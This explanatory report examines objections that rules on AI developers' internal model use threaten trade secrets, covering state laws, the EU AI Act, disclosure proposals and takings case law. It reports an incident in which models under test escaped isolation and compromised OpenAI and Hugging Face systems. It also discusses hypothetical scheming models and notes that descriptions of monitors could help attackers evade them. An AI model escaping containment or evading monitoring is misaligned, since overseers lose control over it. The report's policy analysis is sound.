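# Objections that regulating internal AI use intrudes on trade secrets and research freedom

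## Internal AI use and the rules that already reach it

Internal use of an AI model is its use inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also releases the model to customers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often run their strongest models in-house before anyone else can use them, and they increasingly use those models to help build the next ones. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that require reports on internal use, and the European Union's AI Act may also cover it. Some proposals would go further by adding inspections or limits on the research itself. Opponents object that such rules expose companies' trade secrets and interfere with research freedom.

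Much of the literature uses the term "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development by counting a model as internally deployed once it does useful work, not while its makers are still building it. This distinction is hard to maintain when the useful work is building another model.

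Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build or improve other AI systems. The clearest example is coding. Anthropic's engineers can give its coding tool, Claude Code, access to private codebases, and by the time Kwon and Casper wrote, the company's chief executive had said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of its internal code. OpenAI has also aimed to have AI run experiments. Its chief executive set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, which could analyse experiments as well as write code. A third use is producing training data, where one model writes or selects the examples another learns from.

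The version of a model that employees use can differ substantially from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because their developers left out the usual training to refuse harmful ones. An in-house system may also have permission to change experimental code, start training runs or use other AI systems.

Nearly every dispute about regulation involves the model weights and trade secrets that developers keep in-house. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Training methods and lists of failed experiments can both be trade secrets.

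### Why governments want to see it

Outsiders can learn a lot about a released model from customer complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage. A model that never leaves the company produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a regulator knows only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug makers, who must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Both are licensing regimes, which are much heavier than anything American states now apply to AI.

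Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. A company might unknowingly hand its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the system could gain access and resources as it worked. Or rapid automated progress might give one company great power before anyone outside noticed. Both scenarios were hypothetical in April 2025, and they acknowledge in their report that little public information existed on how companies used their models in-house.

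A more modest case for reporting does not require either scenario to be likely. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Reports from developers are meant to supply the missing evidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in isolated environments, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its released products. The models got around the isolation, reached the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also took control of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026),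 the main driver was a research model that the company had not intended to release. This is the company's own account, though two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour separately.

For regulation, the dates matter more than the technique. One OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. Leaders handled a related security incident on 5 July without grasping its significance, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July started an investigation that connected the two events the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

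For several days the victim did not know where the attack came from, and the developer did not know that its own model was behind it. If the models had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no outsider could have noticed anything. But the case is weaker support for reporting duties than it first appears. The model was being tested rather than used for work, so it was arguably still in development under Kwon and Casper's definition, and a company cannot report an incident that it does not yet understand.

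### What existing law requires

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most capable AI models. California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025, and the other two borrow much of its wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties that affect internal use apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

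Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts in early 2025 and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to include in-house use. The three states have since defined "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays in-house does not trigger the public report required with a new release. Separate clauses require a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction,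 a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

California's emergency office, Cal OES, already runs a portal for these summaries, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most of which takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor.

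| Law | Position in December 2026 | Duties that touch internal use | Unclear or disputed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework; risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incident reports within 15 days | When use counts as "extensive" | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; a filed disclosure statement before developing a frontier model | "Extensive" use; covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | New York State Senate |
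| Illinois SB 315 | Most provisions from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | "Extensive" use | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Safety framework; serious-incident reports; a model report that describes in-house use (Measure 7.1) | Whether the Act reaches a model that its developer never releases | Kwon and Casper |

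The state laws expressly cover unreleased models, but they leave gaps. All three require a developer to review risks before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, and none defines the word. Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps in the California and New York laws. Developers can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, but the laws do not specify which changes require a new disclosure between periodic reports. The state also receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, and has no independent way to check them. Their paper predates the Illinois law, which will partly address the lack of independent checking by requiring audits from 2028.

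It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July incident. Three of the statute's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and OpenAI's account mentions none of these. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident fits the fourth kind, which covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

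In Europe, the dispute is over whether the law covers internal use at all. Duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Kwon and Casper note that the latter includes supplying a system for one's "own use", which suggests that in-house systems count, and that a general-purpose model is covered once its developer builds it into such a system. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four grounds for coverage in Article 2(1) and tests them against the exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also suggests that the Act does not cover a company's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service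 for others and do not affect people's rights.

The research exception may protect a model that writes the code for its successor if that work counts as science. If the work is an ordinary step in making a commercial product, the word "solely" excludes it from the exception. Kwon and Casper regard the exception as narrow, while Pistillo stresses its complexity. After the Hugging Face incident, Andrš (2026) argued in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume an unreleased model is out of scope.

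The Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers may sign to show compliance with the Act. Under Measure 7.1, signatories commit to describing how a model has been used and how they expect to use it, including in the development, oversight or evaluation of other models. This is the most direct request for information about automated AI research in any of these texts. But the description goes in a model report, which is due when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper observe that for a model that stays in-house, the main document is the company's general safety framework.

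### Four kinds of duty

These laws, and the proposals to extend them, place four kinds of burden on a developer. It may have to publish information, such as the safety frameworks required in all three states. It may also have to report information in confidence, such as the summaries of internal-use risk, which the states exempt from public-records requests.

A developer may also have to admit inspectors. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to open the relevant materials to an independent auditor, though the auditor is a private firm that the developer hires and pays. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the European Commission's AI Office would gain three enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including the power to evaluate a model directly.

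Finally, rules may limit what a developer builds or which experiments it runs. Existing state law imposes almost no such limits. New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement mainly covers the company's identity, offices and owners. The first version of the RAISE Act also prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*), but the 2026 text drops that prohibition. A draft Senate bill would revive the idea by letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

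An objection that is strong against one of these duties may be weak against another. Rivals can read a published framework, but they could learn from a confidential summary only if it leaked. Inspecting a model does not make the company say anything, so a complaint about compelled speech fits inspection poorly. However, the inspector's login is another credential that a thief could steal. Unlike a quarterly report, an order to halt a training run stops research outright, though it discloses very little and gives outsiders no access.

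Seven objections recur in the debate. The most familiar is that information a company hands over may reach its competitors and lose the value that secrecy gave it. A related objection is that trade secrets are property, so a government that forces their disclosure has taken property and owes compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other critics invoke the First Amendment and argue that requiring a company to describe its own risks forces it to speak. Critics also object that limits on experiments, or on sharing their results, restrain scientific inquiry itself. Even without a ban, researchers might give up lawful work for fear of breaking a rule or being investigated, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Some critics deny that the agency or state in question has the legal authority to regulate what happens inside a developer at all. The last objection is that every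 outsider with access, and every government file that describes a model, gives spies and thieves another target.

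## What a report on internal AI use can reveal to rivals

AI developers rely heavily on secrecy because other kinds of intellectual property protect little of what they make. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas model weights come from a mathematical training process. A patent must define an invention precisely and cover more than an abstract idea, which rules out many new algorithms and model architectures. Musser attributes most progress in AI to better-chosen data, heavy spending on computing power, management techniques and know-how, which only trade-secret law covers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say the limits of copyright and patent protection are one reason AI companies now sue competitors and former employees over secrets.

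A trade secret, unlike a patent, loses its legal protection once the information is public, and no court can make competitors forget what they have read. Objectors therefore treat even a short mandatory report as a serious matter.

Trade secret law protects a wide range of information. *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (Villasenor, 2025), testimony to a US House subcommittee, lists algorithms, source code, the way a company selects its training data, what it learned in testing, and its plans for future products. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, adds the results of expensive research proving that a process will not work. If a developer's AI agents spend a month on a training method that fails, a competitor that finds out can avoid repeating the work.

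News of a success is similarly useful to rivals, even without the details. Suppose a developer reports that its models can now run experiments for days without help. A competitor learns that this is achievable, though nothing about how to do it, and can invest in its own attempt with less doubt.

In automated AI research, a model could improve an algorithm without anyone at the company understanding the result. Villasenor argues that the company would still own the trade secret, because the legal definition depends on what outsiders know and does not require the owner to understand it. To sue over a theft, though, the company would have to describe the algorithm in some detail.

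Anthropic took this risk seriously when the evaluation group METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research in autumn 2026. METR had extensive access to the company. AP (2026) reported from the published findings that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic decided for itself what to redact, and a company in that position may redact too much. Still, it had agreed to the assessment and let METR publish the main conclusions, so hostility to oversight is not an obvious explanation for the redactions.

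Not every confidential fact has the commercial value that a trade secret requires. Villasenor opposes broad reporting rules but also warns companies not to claim too much as a trade secret, since an engineer who changes jobs must leave the algorithms behind but may take general knowledge and skill. Courts also expect some specificity. Musser reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law on training-data disclosure because Elon Musk's xAI had not shown that answering the law's high-level questions would endanger any secret. xAI has appealed.

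### Four categories of disclosure

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) make one of the most detailed proposals for what reports on internal use should contain. They sort their questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and consider the risks of answering each. They usually recommend publishing a general report and giving the sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. They support this approach with argument and examples of what companies have already disclosed, but they did not test what a competitor could work out from a finished report.

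The questions about capabilities carry the most commercial risk. Developers would say whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a released one, how its abilities differ from those of public models, and how it scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automated AI research. They would also report what share of their in-house inference (running trained models) goes to internal models. Charnock and colleagues accept that a competitor could infer research priorities from the answers, or learn of a new training run well before release. A visible shift of computing power towards internal use might also push competitors to speed up their own automated research, which would harm the public even if no trade secrets were lost.

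The paper proposes that developers give information about model families to auditors and regulators first and publish it after a short delay. Developers could summarise or normalise their computing figures, or report them in confidence or under non-disclosure agreements where no summary is safe. The paper's main concern about benchmarks is cost, so developers would report scores only at major model updates or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A score for an unreleased model also shows competitors what is achievable. Anthropic has accepted that drawback at least once, by publishing detailed results for its Mythos model before release.

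The questions about usage cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A competitor could learn where in the pipeline AI labour is useful, or discover a use it had not thought of. How much it learns depends largely on the level of detail. Few competitors would gain anything in 2026 from reading that a company uses models to generate training data, but the name of the model, the stage of training and the method of filtering could save a competitor a round of experiments. Musser adds that someone who knows how a company collects data can plant manipulated examples online for it to pick up.

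Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing broad descriptions and disclosing the specifics privately. They cite as precedent METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, for which Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR and answered its questions.

Under safety mitigations, developers would describe their monitoring and control systems, how they tested them, and how their models score on tests for misaligned behaviour. Attackers are a bigger worry than rivals here, because they could use a description of a monitoring system to evade it. Charnock and colleagues consider alignment practices, the training methods that shape how a model behaves, safer to discuss than these safeguards because describing those methods generally reveals no specific vulnerability. This addresses the security worry better than the commercial one, because a training method that makes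 a model more reliable could be a valuable secret. For the safeguards, Charnock and colleagues suggest sending encrypted documents to trusted outsiders and publishing redacted accounts.

Governance covers the uses a company forbids, its rules for employees, its planned responses to alarming model behaviour, how often it reviews these policies, and roughly how many people have access to internal models. Most of this would be of little use to a competitor. The access figure is an exception, because a jump from 50 people to 2,000, for example, would suggest that a model had moved from testing into general use. Charnock and colleagues are more concerned about the side effects of disclosure. A company that must publish its findings may avoid examining itself closely, or may cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own. They recommend high-level public summaries and confidential outside reviews.

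They concede that no reporting channel can stop a regulator or evaluator from finding a company's practices inadequate, though confidential reporting can limit public embarrassment. They think developers should accept this risk because finding problems early benefits developers too. The risk is also a weak basis for a trade-secret claim, because the harm comes from official disapproval and not from a competitor using the information.

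The paper is less settled on who should see what. For now, Charnock and colleagues leave developers to decide which answers to publish and which to give in confidence. They do name four priorities:

- which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- broadly, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones
- which safety mitigations are in place
- what proportion of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews, and by what method

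They suggest that the last answer may belong in private reports. The share of computing power is not on the list.

### Inferring a training run from a percentage

Competitors can learn more from a single percentage by combining it with other figures. Suppose a developer must publish the share *s* of its computing power that it devotes each quarter to internal use, meaning running models in-house. A competitor that estimates the developer's total capacity *T* and the capacity serving customers *C* can calculate roughly how much is left for training and experiments as *T*(1 − *s*) − *C*.

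All the figures in this table are invented. Capacity is in thousands of chips.

| Quarter | Total capacity (competitor's estimate) | Serving customers (competitor's estimate) | Internal use (reported share) | Internal use (chips) | Left for training and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 20% | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 550 | 20% | 220 | 330 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 600 | 10% | 120 | 480 |
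| 4 | 1,300 | 650 | 24% | 312 | 338 |

The remainder grows by 10 per cent in the second quarter, which looks like ordinary expansion. In the third quarter it reaches 480, rather than the 363 that the same growth rate would give. The competitor might conclude that a large training run has begun and that the developer took chips from in-house work for it. In the fourth quarter the remainder drops and internal use more than doubles, which could mean that the run has finished and staff have started using the new model. The competitor now has reason to expect a release, perhaps months before the developer announces one.

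The conclusion is only a guess, since a burst of small experiments or a batch of idle chips would produce the same numbers. It also depends on the competitor's estimates of total capacity, and an error that changes from one quarter to the next can ruin the inference. If the competitor puts total capacity 10 per cent too low in both the second and third quarters, the remainder still jumps, from 242 to 372. If it guesses 10 per cent too high in the second quarter and 10 per cent too low in the third, the remainder falls from 418 to 372.

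Public estimates of AI developers' computing capacity already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer reported the share of its computing that goes to internal AI use, rivals could therefore learn more from that figure than if they had no estimate of the total.

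Reporting in ranges is the simplest defence. The developer could then report internal use as "under 25 per cent" in all four quarters. The competitor's estimate of the third-quarter remainder would run from 300 to 600, which fits both a new training run and ordinary growth. The drawback is that a rise from 24 to 26 per cent would change the reported range, while a much larger rise from 1 to 24 per cent would not.

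If the developer published each figure a year late, it could protect the timing of its release, because competitors would probably see the third-quarter dip only after the new model was on sale. The public would also lose its early warning, although a regulator could still receive the current figure in confidence.

The developer could normalise its figures by setting internal use in the first quarter at 100 and reporting later quarters relative to it, giving 100, 110, 60 and 156. Without the starting value, a competitor could not easily convert these figures into chips, but it could still see the dip and the rebound. A yearly average share of 18.5 per cent would hide both. Each average would have to cover a separate year, because if the developer updated a rolling average every quarter, a competitor that knew one year's quarterly figures could work out each new one by subtraction.

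Another possibility is to combine several companies' figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to measure the automation of AI research and rates scores on standard capability tests as low in sensitivity. It suggests confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide aggregates, for the distribution of computing power and its share of research spending. Aggregation offers limited protection because there are few frontier developers. Each company could subtract its own figure from the total, which would reveal the other's exact figure if there were two companies, but only the combined figure for the other four if there were five.

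Making a published figure less precise, or delaying it, can also defeat its purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they divide computing power among activities, so that outsiders can check whether an agreed slowdown is real. In their illustration, research on improving capabilities takes 66 per cent of computing power without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. A competitor who saw such a breakdown would have little left to estimate about how the company divides its computing power. But if companies published only wide ranges, or published after a long delay, the public would find it much harder to see whether the slowdown had happened.

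### What developers already publish

Developers publish many of these facts themselves, which is the most direct reply to the objection. In September 2026 Anthropic released figures on automation, oversight and computing power to give the public and governments a better view of AI development, as it explained in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work.

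The disclosure included a good deal about method. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic also disclosed that its live monitoring system had blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Its computing figures covered a single week in July, about two months before publication, so they show competitors no trend.

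In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported an internal experiment on choosing the next step in difficult research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. By October, Claude was writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). OpenAI has published comparable measures, including the speed of experiments and how often its coding agents succeed at research tasks, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

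Both companies have since gone further and published information that developers guarded a few months earlier. OpenAI posted its pretraining loss over time on its website in November, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, remarks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve to help companies agree on limits to the pace of development.

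Once a company has published a fact, it is no longer a trade secret, so Anthropic could not object on this ground if a state asked for the August figure of 26 per cent. The methods behind the figure can still be secret, because nobody can work out from a percentage how Anthropic built its research agents, what instructions they follow or which designs failed. Those details are likely to be valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a bet on AI that improves itself, with a warning to investors that the company will lose to its competitors if it fails to achieve this. Mowshowitz also notes that readers can work out the company's third-quarter results from the filing, which did not state them, so voluntary disclosure carries the same risk of inference as a mandatory report.

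The reply is weaker on timing and selection. Publishing Anthropic's August figure does not reveal its November figure or Google's figures. Developers also choose what to publish and when. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruitment, and to omit weak ones or report them selectively. A reporting duty would remove that choice, and a company partway through an unannounced training run could have a sound commercial reason to withhold a figure it had willingly published the previous quarter.

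## When forced disclosure takes property

The takings objection rests on the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property for public use "without just compensation", which the Fourteenth Amendment extends to the states. Governments may take property if they pay for it, so an AI developer that won a takings case would usually receive money, and the disclosure law would stay in force.

A court has to decide whether the information is property, whether the law takes it, and whether the owner has a way to get compensation. The leading case on all three points is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), which held that a trade secret is property under the Fifth Amendment if state law recognises it as property. Patents may have less protection, so a company that keeps an invention secret may have a better claim than one that patents it. Musser notes that a federal appeals court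 refused in 2006 to let patent owners bring constitutional claims over government infringement, and that the Supreme Court called patents "public franchises" in 2018.

It is harder to decide whether a law takes the secret. Under what Musser calls the "total wipeout" rule, a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of property is automatically a taking. The rule may not cover trade secrets, although publishing one seems to fit it because the owner can no longer stop anyone from using the secret. The rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about land, in which the Supreme Court warned that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless.

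If the wipeout rule does not apply, courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They ask how much value the owner lost and whether the regulation upset expectations the owner reasonably relied on when investing. They also ask whether the government's action resembles a seizure or a general rule that spreads burdens for the common good. Courts have no formula for weighing these factors, and a single factor can decide a case.

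An owner who can sue for compensation after a taking normally cannot get an injunction to stop it. The Tucker Act allows such suits against the federal government.

### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the federal government before selling them. Registration required test data, and the company had spent more than $23.6 million producing its health, safety and environmental data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could publish some of this data. It could also rely on one company's data when considering another company's application, which saved the second company the cost of testing. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property, and a district court barred the EPA from applying the provisions that allowed them.

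Congress had changed the rules on secrecy twice, so the Supreme Court sorted the data by the date on which Monsanto had submitted it.

| Date of submission | What the statute provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing health and safety data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Companies could mark data as trade secrets, which the EPA then could not publish, or use for a competitor without consent | Possible taking |
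| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose health, safety and environmental data, even if it was a trade secret | No taking |

In the middle period Monsanto had an explicit government guarantee, and the Court considered it reasonable to rely on one. After 1978 the company knew the terms and submitted its data anyway to obtain a registration. The Court held that this was not a taking as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

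The earliest period was the most contentious. A general criminal law already punished federal officials who disclosed trade secrets without authority, but the majority did not see it as a promise to the companies. The majority reasoned that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern, so Monsanto should have foreseen that the government might one day decide to publish its data. According to ELR's case summary, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co*, Justice O'Connor disagreed because the criminal law and the absence of any provision for disclosure had given companies good reason to expect confidentiality.

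Even for the middle period, the Court did not award Monsanto any money. Under the 1978 rules, a competitor that relied on another company's data during the first 15 years generally had to offer to pay for it. If the two could not agree on a price, either could start binding arbitration. Monsanto had to use that process first, and would have no claim left if the award covered the lost market value of its data. Otherwise it could sue under the Tucker Act. The district court had therefore been wrong to block the provisions, and all of them stayed in force. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) incorrectly describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

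### Why the tobacco companies won

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to report the added ingredients in each brand, in descending order of amount. The state would publish the lists if its health department found a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and the attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

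The companies had tried and failed to copy one another's products. They could identify the chemicals in a rival's cigarette but could not work out the recipe. An ordered list of ingredients would have made the recipe much easier to work out.

In *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit ruled for the companies by two votes to one. A panel of judges had first upheld the law, but the court withdrew that decision and reheard the case. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

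Judge Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors. The companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, because Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and neither the federal government nor the other states in evidence published full recipes by brand. The possible loss was enormous, since some brands were worth billions of dollars. Torruella thought these two factors might not be enough, so he relied on the third, the character of the government's action. The law would destroy the secrets entirely for a speculative benefit, because the state had to show only that publication "could" help. Texas collected similar lists in confidence, and Minnesota disclosed only whether a product contained certain harmful substances. No evidence suggested that these methods would fail in Massachusetts.

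Judge Selya considered the balancing unnecessary. He read *Monsanto* to mean that disclosing a secret its owner reasonably expected to keep is enough for a taking. He also saw no principled reason to limit the total wipeout rule to land, because the value of both land and secrets depends on the owner's right to keep others out.

Judge Lipez, dissenting, pointed out that Massachusetts had not published anything. The companies had brought a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as written before anyone knows how officials will apply it. If the state published only a few harmful ingredients, the companies might lose little and the public might gain a lot. Lipez would have waited until the state decided to publish something. Under the state's regulations, a company could suspend such a decision by suing.

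Torruella thought waiting was risky for the companies, because once they had submitted their lists under a law that allowed publication, a court could treat them as having accepted its terms, as Monsanto had after 1978. The court therefore struck down all the ingredient rules, including the duty to give the lists to the state. Musser attributes this outcome to the lack of a compensation mechanism. But Torruella noted that an injunction is not normally available in a takings case, and left this one in place because Massachusetts had not objected to it on appeal. The companies never challenged a separate duty in the same law to report nicotine yields.

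Federal courts in California are bound by the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) rather than by *Philip Morris*. *Stolfi* rejected a facial challenge to an Oregon law on drug prices. Under that law, Oregon may not publish trade secrets unless the public interest requires it. Drug makers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and the state had not published any of them.

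The Ninth Circuit doubted that the total wipeout rule applies to trade secrets and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the drug makers. Some secrets are collections of data, and Oregon might publish only part of a collection, leaving the rest valuable. All three judges agreed that the takings claim failed, although one relied only on Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception. They did not hold that Oregon could publish any particular secret without paying.

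PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, argues in its Supreme Court petition that under this reasoning its members could never bring a takings claim over a trade secret. xAI, which makes its own takings claim against California's training-data law, filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the case in March, and the Court then asked Oregon to respond (*Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026).

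### Three duties on internal use

Suppose a developer's AI agents select training data by a method that no competitor knows. A state could require the developer to post the method online, describe it to an agency in confidence, or submit a confidential report that the agency later publishes.

A developer has its best claim when it must post its method publicly, because competitors could use the method immediately and the developer could not stop them. How much property it lost would depend on what counts as the property. If the method is worth $50 million and belongs to a training recipe worth $1 billion, the developer loses everything if the property is the method, but only 5 per cent if it is the whole recipe. The Ninth Circuit accepted that publishing a secret made up of a single fact may destroy all its value. A developer that challenged the publication of a specific method would therefore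 have a stronger case than the drug makers, who had to show that every possible publication would be a taking.

Present law mostly avoids this problem. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety frameworks they publish.

The takings claim is much weaker when the report is confidential. A developer loses its property right in a secret when it gives the secret to someone who has no duty to protect it, but keeps that right when the recipient is an agency that must keep the secret. The developer can still use the method, and its competitors still cannot. The disclosure therefore does not wipe out the secret's value, and it causes little or no loss to weigh under *Penn Central*. The tobacco companies that fought Massachusetts over its disclosure law had complied with a Texas law that kept their reports confidential, and had not challenged it.

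Part of the takings claim remains even if the regulator publishes nothing, because *Monsanto* also concerned the EPA's use of one company's data to approve a competitor's product. Similarly, if one developer's report to an AI regulator described an unusually good way to catch sabotage by an in-house model, the regulator might require every developer to adopt it. Competitors would then benefit from the first developer's research, and that developer could argue that the state had taken its secret. A rule that the regulator may use each report only to assess the company that filed it would largely remove this risk.

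A promise of confidentiality can also fail to keep information secret. Torruella worried that members of the public might use the Massachusetts public-records law to obtain the ingredient lists, regardless of what the health department intended. A leak could do as much commercial damage as publication, but the developer would find it harder to argue that the reporting duty itself is a taking, because the state would not have decided to release anything.

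Whether an agency takes property by publishing a report it received in confidence depends largely on what the law guaranteed when the developer filed it. If a state banned publication in 2027 and repealed the ban in 2029, publishing the reports from 2027 would resemble disclosing the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, and the state might owe compensation. Reports filed after the repeal would resemble the data Monsanto submitted after 1978.

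The three states exempt summaries of internal-use risk from public-records requests, but this may be a weaker promise of secrecy than Monsanto had. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute forbade the EPA to publish trade secrets, whereas a records exemption may only let an agency refuse to release a document. A developer would argue that any exemption implies a promise of secrecy. The state could answer that the Court in *Monsanto* required an express promise, though it was describing an industry with a much longer history of regulation than AI has.

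### Giving up secrecy in order to operate

A state might try to avoid a takings claim by making disclosure a condition of doing business. *Monsanto* supports this approach, because the Supreme Court reasoned that a company that valued its secrets more than the American market could sell its pesticides abroad.

However, the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits such bargains by restricting a government's power to make people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court said that the right to build on one's own land is not a government benefit, even if the owner needs a permit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that raisin growers had not made a voluntary exchange when they had to surrender 47 per cent of their crop to sell the rest.

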